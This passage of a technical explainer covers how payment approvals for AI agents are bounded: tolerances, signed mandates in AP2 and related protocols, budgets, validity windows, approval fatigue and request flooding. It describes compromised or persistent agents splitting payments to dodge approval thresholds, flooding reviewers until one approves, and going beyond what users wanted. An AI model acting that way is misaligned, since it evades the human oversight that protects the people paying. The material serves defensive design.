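The manager also has to know about the tolerance, so her screen should show "EUR 200.00, at most EUR 205.00". Otherwise she has agreed only to EUR 200. It is better if the seller doesn't know the limit, because a seller who does can charge EUR 205 every time, much as a trading bot pushes a swap's output down to the minimum the trader will accept.

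### Lower prices and different goods

The formula allows any lower price without a new approval. The manager usually wants this, but a much lower price can mean that the offer has changed. A room for EUR 120 may come without free cancellation, or the hotel may have dropped one of the two nights. If the record includes the cancellation terms and the dates, the second part of the rule catches both changes. For terms the record leaves out, the company can also set a minimum price and ask for a new approval if the price falls below it.

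A substitute can cost the same as the original, so checking the price isn't enough. If a shop replaces a new EUR 200 printer with a refurbished one at EUR 200, the software should ask for approval again because the product number has changed.

If the manager doesn't mind which substitute she gets, she can approve a list instead of being asked about each one. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for AP2, the Google protocol whose approval card came up earlier, includes an example that accepts either red or blue shoes, together with one particular pair of socks. An order fails the check if it includes both pairs of shoes or leaves out the socks.

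### Large payments in small parts

Many companies require approval only above a certain amount. If the threshold is EUR 1,000, the agent needs approval to pay EUR 1,240 but not to pay EUR 620 twice. The agent may have split the payment to avoid needing approval, or the supplier may have sent two invoices. Either way, the software has to add up recent payments to detect that the total exceeds the threshold.

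ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, has such a cumulative limit. By default, it allows a user's agents five actions other than reads, or $200, within 600 seconds. Beyond that, the person must approve again, even if an earlier approval covers similar actions. In tests on the running gateway, ASU blocked the researchers' attempts to split a large payment.

An agent that stayed just under $200 in every ten-minute window could still spend almost $28,800 in a day, unless another rule stopped it. The company should also add a daily or monthly limit.

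Scheduled payments have to count toward spending limits too. Otherwise, an agent could schedule ten payments on Monday for Wednesday, each of which fits the budget only because the other nine haven't gone out yet. The payment provider Dakota includes scheduled payments in its totals and assigns each to the period in which it falls due. It has separate limits for each payee and for the agent as a whole, so software that checks only the payee limits could schedule payments that exceed the agent's overall limit.

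Sometimes a limit on the number of payments works better than a limit on their total. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActWithin*, describe a payer who approves four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer also approves one alternative recipient for each, but allows only one replacement. The business then decides to replace the recipient of the 12 units. A compromised agent starts paying before the payment service can verify that decision:

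| Limit on replacements | What the agent can do | Units paid to the wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 12 units in total | Pay 12 to the old recipient and 4 to each of three unwanted alternatives | 24 |
| One replacement | Pay 12 to the old recipient and 4 to one unwanted alternative | 16 |

The total can't be lower than 12, because the agent must be able to replace the largest payout. That total also allows three small replacements nobody wanted. No limit can get below 16 without blocking a plan that the payer approved. In tests on larger sets of payments, counting replacements cut the worst possible loss by about 3% to 17%, a modest gain. Verifying the current plan before paying would remove the loss, where the deadline allows it.

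### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

AP2 supports both exact approvals and approvals with limits. Google has handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed approval a mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may pay.

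If the person is present, she approves a closed mandate for one finished cart:

1. The merchant puts together the cart, with items and prices, and signs it.
2. A trusted screen, which must not use a language model, shows the cart to the person.
3. She approves, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed cart.
4. Before completing the order, the merchant checks that this hash matches the latest version of the cart.

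If the merchant has issued a new cart with a different price, the hashes differ and the old mandate no longer works.

If the person wants the agent to buy something later, she approves an open mandate, which states limits. The AP2 documentation gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The mandate names the agent's key, and when the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs a closed mandate with that key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the purchase against the limits she signed. AP2's *Payment Mandate* and the checkout rules define these among others:

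| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Amount range | At most EUR 205, with an optional minimum |
| Budget | At most EUR 15,000 in total |
| Recurrence | Monthly, at most 12 times |
| Payees | This supplier only |
| Payment date | Between December 7 and 11 |
| Items | The red shoes or the blue ones |

The payment companies receive the limits on amount, while the merchant receives only the limits on what the agent may buy and from whom, so the merchant may not learn how much more the buyer would have paid. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, and its sample mandates last one hour.

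When a purchase doesn't clearly fit an open mandate, the merchant can return the error `unresolved_constraint` and have the person approve the finished cart herself. A merchant might do this if the mandate doesn't name a specific product. This is a sensible fallback, but the purchase has to wait for her approval, and she may not be available.

The specification is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum of an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the example beside that definition is 100.50. A sample mandate uses 20000 for $200, and a program that read this as dollars would allow purchases a hundred times too large. The wording on recurrence is also imprecise. If a program counts only earlier payments, it would allow a thirteenth payment under a limit of 12.

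### Budgets that don't add up

Kodathala and colleagues tested version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference software, which rejected all their attempts to use a mandate for a different payment. The agent couldn't hide an amount in a second field, redirect the money with a misleading payee name, or change a payee or currency that the mandate had fixed.

Budgets were weaker because the software adds up spending only if the company that integrates it stores past payments and supplies them with each check. Without that record, two payments that were each below the budget both passed, so an agent with a budget of EUR 1,000 could pay EUR 620 twice.

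The specification requires this record, so an integrator who doesn't keep it would be at fault. But the omission is easy to miss in testing, because a single payment above the budget still fails. Whoever keeps the record must also see every payment under the mandate. If the agent can pay through two providers and each adds up only its own payments, neither will notice when the combined total exceeds the budget.

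AP2 has a similar weakness with repeated purchases. After presenting a mandate, the agent's software must wait for a rejection before it tries to use that mandate for another purchase. Payment companies are allowed, but not required, to refuse overlapping purchases. AP2 assumes any agent could be an attacker, so it calls for developers to enforce the wait in ordinary code that the language model can't influence. A check by the payment company would be safer, because a compromised agent program could skip its own check.

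### What other checkout protocols do

UCP can use AP2's mandates. Once a shop and an agent's software agree to use them, neither may fall back to an unprotected checkout. The error that comes closest to covering a changed price is `mandate_scope_mismatch`, which means the mandate belongs to a different checkout.

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documentation describes a standard, which Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta, that limits the merchant to a maximum charge, whereas UCP requires an exact total. Under the protocol's *Delegate payment* rules, a payment token works once, for one merchant and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a stated time.

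| Approval | What it fixes | If the total changes before payment |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, closed mandate | The exact cart | The merchant must refuse |
| AP2, open mandate | The limits | The purchase continues if it stays within them |
| UCP with AP2 | The exact cart | The merchant must refuse |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A maximum amount | The token still works up to the maximum |

The request that completes a purchase in the Agentic Commerce Protocol contains the token but no expected total. The protocol's *Checkout* page lists errors such as missing stock and declined cards, but none for a changed price. If the manager approved EUR 200 and the agent's software set the maximum to EUR 250, the merchant could charge EUR 240 without breaking any limit in the token.

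The software should therefore set the maximum to the approved total plus the tolerance, which is EUR 205 for the room. It should also fetch the current total just before paying. The payment company Adyen offers an optional step for this in its version of the checkout. During shopping, Adyen asks the merchant's server for the current price, tax and stock whenever the shopper changes the address or quantity. This keeps the agent's figures up to date, but someone still has to compare them with what the manager approved.

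### The cost of a standing grant

An open mandate for monthly payments is a standing grant, and so is the approval ASU creates when the manager ticks "allow similar" on a request. ASU's gateway builds the grant from the payment she has just approved. Later payments may differ only in the amount, up to a cap, and in free text of limited length. The recipient and account always stay the same. Each grant applies to one tool in one session and has an expiry time, a limit on the number of uses, and a limit on the total amount paid.

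Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tries to reuse an approval for a different recipient:

| Simulated approver | Attacks that succeeded without grants | With grants |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the card but sometimes misses a difference | 20% | 0% |
| Often approves without reading | 30% | 70% |

Without a grant, the changed payment appears as an ordinary request, and the attentive approver overlooks the new recipient one time in five. With a grant, the gateway makes an exact comparison instead of relying on the approver's judgment. The careless approver does worse with a grant because one unread approval can release several later actions. The researchers chose how often each approver makes mistakes, so the percentages are little evidence about real people, but it is plausible that grants help attentive approvers and hurt careless ones.

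For the supplier who sends a similar invoice every month, the company could allow up to EUR 1,300 per payment and EUR 15,000 a year. The company would be prudent to offer the manager this option only after she has approved a few of the invoices individually, because by then the account has proved correct and she knows what amount is normal.

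## How long an approval should last

A price limit caps the amount of a payment, but not how long the agent may wait before making it. An approval involves two time limits. The first starts when the system sends the request and sets how long it waits for an answer. The second, called the validity window, starts when the finance manager approves and sets how long the agent can use her approval. She answered the request for EUR 1,240.00 within 20 minutes, but her approval had to last almost two days, until Wednesday's payment run.

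### Waiting for an answer

Deployment tools, which install new versions of software, often pause for approval. AWS, GitHub and Codefresh's *Approval step* all state how long the pause lasts, and OpenClaw does the same for an agent's pending commands.

| System | How long a request waits | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| CIBA, example in the specification | 120 seconds | The request expires |
| OpenClaw | 30 minutes by default | OpenClaw treats it as a denial |
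| AWS CodePipeline | 7 days by default, adjustable from 5 minutes to 60 days | The step fails and the release stops |
| Codefresh | 7 days by default | The company can set an automatic approval or rejection |
| GitHub, older server version | 30 days | The job fails |
| LangGraph | No limit | It keeps waiting |

These times differ partly because some approvers can respond sooner than others. CIBA's 120 seconds suit a customer who has just pressed "Pay" and is holding the phone, while a software release may have to wait for a colleague to return from a long weekend. Deployment tools also use few computing resources while they wait. A paused Codefresh pipeline uses none, and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a workflow that can wait for months without keeping an agent running.

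A long wait before approval is still a problem, because the information behind the request gets older. If the manager opens Monday's request on Friday, she may approve a payment based on four-day-old information, even if the money leaves a second after she approves it. The system should fetch the current facts when she opens the request.

An unanswered request should count as a refusal, at least for payments. In Agno's *HITL Timeout Example*, the developer chooses whether a request that times out leads to approval, a skipped step or a canceled workflow. The example approves a draft email after five seconds. Automatic approval may be fine for a message about a team lunch, but it would let the invoice payment go out without anyone's approval. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24, which handles an absent approver better.

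### Using the approval

Figures for the second clock are harder to find. The earlier figures of one hour for RFC 9396's payment token and AP2's mandates, and 65 seconds for an x402 transfer, are examples rather than defaults. UCP's six hours is a default, but it applies to the shop's order. The EU's Article 5 sets no lifetime for a payment code.

Deployment tools hardly need a separate time limit on an approval once it is given, because the approved job normally starts right away. On GitHub, for example, the button is labeled "Approve and deploy". A payment approval often has to be sent to another company or wait for a payment date. If a bearer token carries the approval, anyone who steals the token can use it until it expires. This is a good reason to make the token expire quickly, even when the manager's decision can safely remain valid for longer.

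### A model of the validity window

A short window leaves less time for facts to change, but more approvals expire before the action runs. A simple model shows the tradeoff. Suppose relevant facts change at an average rate of `r` per minute, and the action runs after a random delay that averages four minutes. If the window of `T` minutes closes first, the agent asks again and the manager approves again:

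```
chance of a change within the window = 1 − exp(−r × T)
share of actions executed in time    = 1 − exp(−T / 4)
prompts per completed action         = 1 / (1 − exp(−T / 4))
```

With `r` = 0.02, a relevant fact changes once every 50 minutes on average:

| Window | Chance of a change within the window | Prompts per completed action | Executed actions whose facts had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.0% | 4.52 | 1.0% |
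| 5 minutes | 9.5% | 1.40 | 3.9% |
| 15 minutes | 25.9% | 1.02 | 6.8% |
| 60 minutes | 69.9% | 1.00 | 7.4% |

The last column is lower than the second because most actions run well before the window closes. It follows from the same assumptions:

```
1 − 0.25 / (0.25 + r) × (1 − exp(−(0.25 + r) × T)) / (1 − exp(−0.25 × T))
```

Without any expiry, this share would also be about 7.4%. The five-minute window therefore prevents only about half of the outdated executions and requires 40% more prompts.

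The model's numbers are invented, and its assumptions often fail. The company pays invoices on Wednesdays, not after a random delay of a few minutes, so a 15-minute window would expire every time, however often the manager approved. The model predicts 1.02 prompts. Changes also come in clusters, for example when a supplier sends a batch of corrected invoices, and an attacker can make a change seconds after the approval.

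The model also measures time only from when the manager taps "Approve". If the system loaded the facts 20 minutes before the tap, there is already a 33% chance that one has changed, so a five-minute window after the tap offers less protection than it seems to. Finally, the model assumes she reads every prompt with the same care.

### Approval fatigue

People stop reading prompts when they see too many, an effect called approval fatigue. Researchers studied it in software warnings long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. They also cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when installing an app. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that the effect of a warning depended strongly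 on its design, so habituation is at least partly a design problem.

Supervising an agent is more demanding than dismissing a warning because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and likely to cause trouble later. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore come from habit instead of trust, which is a reason to be cautious about offering the manager a standing grant just because she has approved several similar payments.

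Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. A sandbox then cut the number of prompts by 84%. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that commands inside the sandbox need fewer prompts because its limits already make them safer. The 84% figure doesn't measure accidents or show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

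Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak human review had contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval, 31 involved prompts with too little information, and some involved both. One such prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, not what the script would do.

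### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. That doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are probably harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves the other 990, a rate of 99%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random approves only 97%, but on average lets through 9.7 of the 10 dangerous ones.

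Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently push back on some questions. But plans are a poor comparison for permission prompts, because users may reject a safe plan when they want a different design, and because plans come up less often.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

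That decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so it comes from comparing different people. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic reviewer, a language model that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, even if careful employees caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would miss nearly half of them.

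An automatic reviewer can also apply an approval too broadly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated something, such as an earlier approval for a similar action, as consent. Binding each approval to one payload would prevent it from carrying over to a similar action.

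### Floods of requests

An agent can exploit reviewers' fatigue by asking for approval until somebody says yes. Attackers already do this with login requests on phones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to exhaust the people who supervise agents.

Most agent software does little to prevent a flood of approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven rows of their runtime audit, and none limited how many requests could be pending or how quickly they could arrive. In five runtimes, a single model turn created 20 pending approvals. Microsoft's toolkit accepted 50, leaving such limits to the surrounding software.

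ASU has four limits by default:

- Each session can have one pending request, and identical retries count as the same request.
- Each user can have three pending requests across all sessions.
- A session can make six calls per minute.
- Three denials lock the requester out.

With these limits off, flooding always succeeded against a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked a difference. Turning the limits on reduced the success rate to between 45% and 60% of trials. The limits reduce the number of requests, but the approver can still make a mistake on each one that remains. If an approver wrongly accepts a request with probability `p`, the probability of wrongly accepting at least one of `n` independent requests is `1 − (1 − p)^n`. For `p` = 0.2, that is about 99% with 20 requests and 49% with three.

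An agent can cause a flood of requests without being hostile. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a refusal, so one denied action can lead to several different requests. A system that merges only identical requests will show these separately. Claude Code's auto mode prompts the user after its automatic reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. For the invoice agent, a lockout would also stop legitimate payments until someone investigated, but that is usually better than letting it keep asking.

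### Better ways to limit an approval

Short approval windows make sense for facts that change quickly, such as a room price or an exchange rate, and a swap contract can enforce its own deadline. An invoice amount is much more stable, so asking the manager again every 15 minutes would mostly teach her to approve without checking.

The system could also cancel an approval when a specific event occurs, such as the invoice changing, the supplier getting a new bank account or the payment run finishing. In the model above, canceling approvals only when a relevant fact changed would require 1.08 prompts per completed action and let no outdated action run. The five-minute window needs 1.40 prompts and still lets some outdated actions run. But canceling by event works only if the system receives notice of every relevant event before it pays. If a notice gets lost, the approval stays valid, so the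 company still needs a final expiry time and the checks at execution.

The manager could reduce interruptions by reviewing the day's invoices together each afternoon, with the documents in front of her. But the morning's requests would wait several hours, and one careless tap could release the whole batch. The software should keep a separate digest for each invoice so that it can drop a changed invoice without canceling the rest. It has to drop that invoice before the manager authenticates the batch with the bank, because any later deletion invalidates the bank's code.

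Reducing prompts for reversible actions would probably help more. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. Risk depends on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Claude Code's auto mode similarly allows edits inside a project without review, because developers can inspect them in the version history.

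For the invoice agent, reading invoices and preparing drafts wouldn't need approval, but sending money would. The company also has to consider an action's consequences. Changing a supplier's account number is easy to undo on Tuesday, but not after Wednesday's payment has gone to the new account.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. Simulations by Kodathala and colleagues give this some support. Under their central assumptions about fatigue, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked for approval of every action and 62% when it never asked. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, and most of those attacks used actions that no longer required approval. Under other fatigue assumptions, the policies ranked differently.

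Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan tested a design in which participants wrote their own permission rules. They were asked about fewer excessive actions than participants using the other designs, but approved a larger share of the ones they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran under this design, participants had approved 133 when asked, and their rules had allowed the other 15 automatically.

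### What expiry adds to the other checks

Expiry matters less once the payment service compares the payload, confirms that the approval is live and checks the invoice's version. In the model, `r` then covers only the changes these checks miss. If they catch nine in ten, `r` falls from 0.02 to 0.002, and a 50-minute window has the same 9.5% chance of an undetected change as a five-minute window without the checks.

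The policy will always miss some changes, such as a credit note that the accounting software stores separately. Expiry limits how long an approval can still be used after such a change. It also prevents a payment stuck in a queue from going through much later, even if nobody remembered to withdraw the approval. A stolen approval stops working once it expires, and the service can eventually delete old nonces.

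Expiry doesn't detect changes made before the approval expires, and it doesn't prevent the approval from being used twice in that time. It can also contribute to a double payment. Suppose the bank pays at 17:59, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent retries at 18:01, after the approval has expired. If the service refuses the retry, the agent could conclude that the payment failed and seek approval for another. As with a used nonce, the service should return any saved result before checking whether to refuse the request, and apply the expiry check only to payments that haven't started.

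If the invoice approval expires on Wednesday at 18:00, there are nine hours to recover from a fault in the 09:00 payment run. If the run slips to Thursday, the manager gets one more request, and by then it is reasonable to ask whether the company still owes EUR 1,240.00.
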